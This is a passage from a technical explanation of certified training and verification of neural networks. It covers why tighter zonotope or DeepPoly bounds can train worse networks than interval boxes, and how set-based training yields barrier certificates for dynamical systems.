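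The training method alone does not determine how many correlations a verifier needs. In the experiment with backward substitution, Singh and colleagues could not predict from the training method how many layers were necessary. A verifier could instead measure how many correlations it needs by comparing the margin bounds with and without reduction on a few test images before setting a generator limit.

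### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2022) that training with tighter bounds, such as those from zonotopes, often produces networks with lower certified accuracy than training with boxes does. They attribute this to two properties of the tighter bounds, discontinuity and sensitivity, which make the loss harder to minimise by gradient descent.

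A bound is discontinuous if a tiny change in the weights can make it jump. This can happen with a hybrid zonotope that keeps the correlations of stable neurons but uses the box rule for unstable ones. Consider the margin ReLU(z) − z + 0.5, which is always at least 0.5. If z has the range [0, 2], the neuron is stable, the terms in z cancel and the lower bound is 0.5. If the range becomes [−0.01, 2], the box rule gives the ReLU a fresh symbol with range [0, 2], and the bound falls to −1.5. The DeepZ rule would lower it only to about 0.49.

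DeepPoly's bounds can jump as well. In Neuton's version, the lower line for an unstable neuron is 0 if l + u is negative and z otherwise. For a range of [−1, u], the lower bound on ReLU(z) + 0.5 is 0.5 when u is just below 1 and drops to −0.5 when u reaches 1.

Order reduction is another source of jumps in the training loss. In the two-input network, two generators tie under Girard's score, but only one of them can be replaced without lowering the margin bound. A tiny weight change during training could switch which one is replaced and make the loss jump. A full interval hull avoids this because its half-widths are sums of absolute values, which change continuously with the weights. Fixing the choice of generators also avoids it. A partial hull with a score-based ranking may therefore suit verification better than training.

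The DeepZ rule without reduction is continuous because, as a neuron becomes stable, the error term shrinks to 0 and the slope approaches 0 or 1. Discontinuity therefore cannot explain poor results with DeepZ, but sensitivity to the weights might. Within one layer, a box's half-widths are sums of the previous half-widths, weighted by the absolute values of the network's weights. DeepZ also multiplies the generators by slopes of the form u/(u − l), which depend on all earlier weights. Changing one weight in the first layer can therefore change the slopes in every later layer, so the gradient predicts the effect of a larger step less reliably than it does with boxes.

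A developer can train a network with boxes and then verify it with a more precise method without affecting soundness. This may certify more inputs without adding computation to training, but the theoretical limits of interval analysis described earlier still limit what training with boxes can achieve.

### Training with zonotopes

Zonotope training can nevertheless succeed when the goal is a proof. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* trains networks used to prove that a physical system never enters an unsafe state. The network assigns each state a number, which must be positive for unsafe states and at most 0 for starting states. Wherever the number equals 0, the system's motion must make it decrease, so a system that begins in a starting state cannot reach an unsafe one.

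The method encloses the network's outputs for each of these sets of states in a zonotope. If the lower bound over the unsafe states is y, the loss term for those states is max(0, −y + s) for a small positive constant s, so it is 0 only when y is at least s. The other two conditions have similar terms. A total loss of 0 proves safety, so the method needs no separate verification step after training. The paper reports that the method handles complex nonlinear systems and scales well with the number of state variables.

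Order reduction has to preserve the input's noise symbols here because the method uses them to discard parts of the state space where the network cannot output 0. Koller and colleagues similarly use them to trace unsafe values back to inputs.

At a later step, reduction loses no precision. To check how the network's output changes as the system moves, the method takes the inner product of a zonotope for the network's gradient and a zonotope for the system's motion. This can create a generator for every pair of noise symbols. But the result is a single number and the loss uses only its upper bound, so the verifier can replace the generators with the sum of their absolute values.

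This result limits the scope of the paradox but does not contradict it. The barrier network only has to satisfy three conditions on a known system, whereas a classifier also has to be accurate on new images. Zonotope training can therefore be good enough to produce proofs for barrier networks, while boxes remain the better choice for training robust classifiers.
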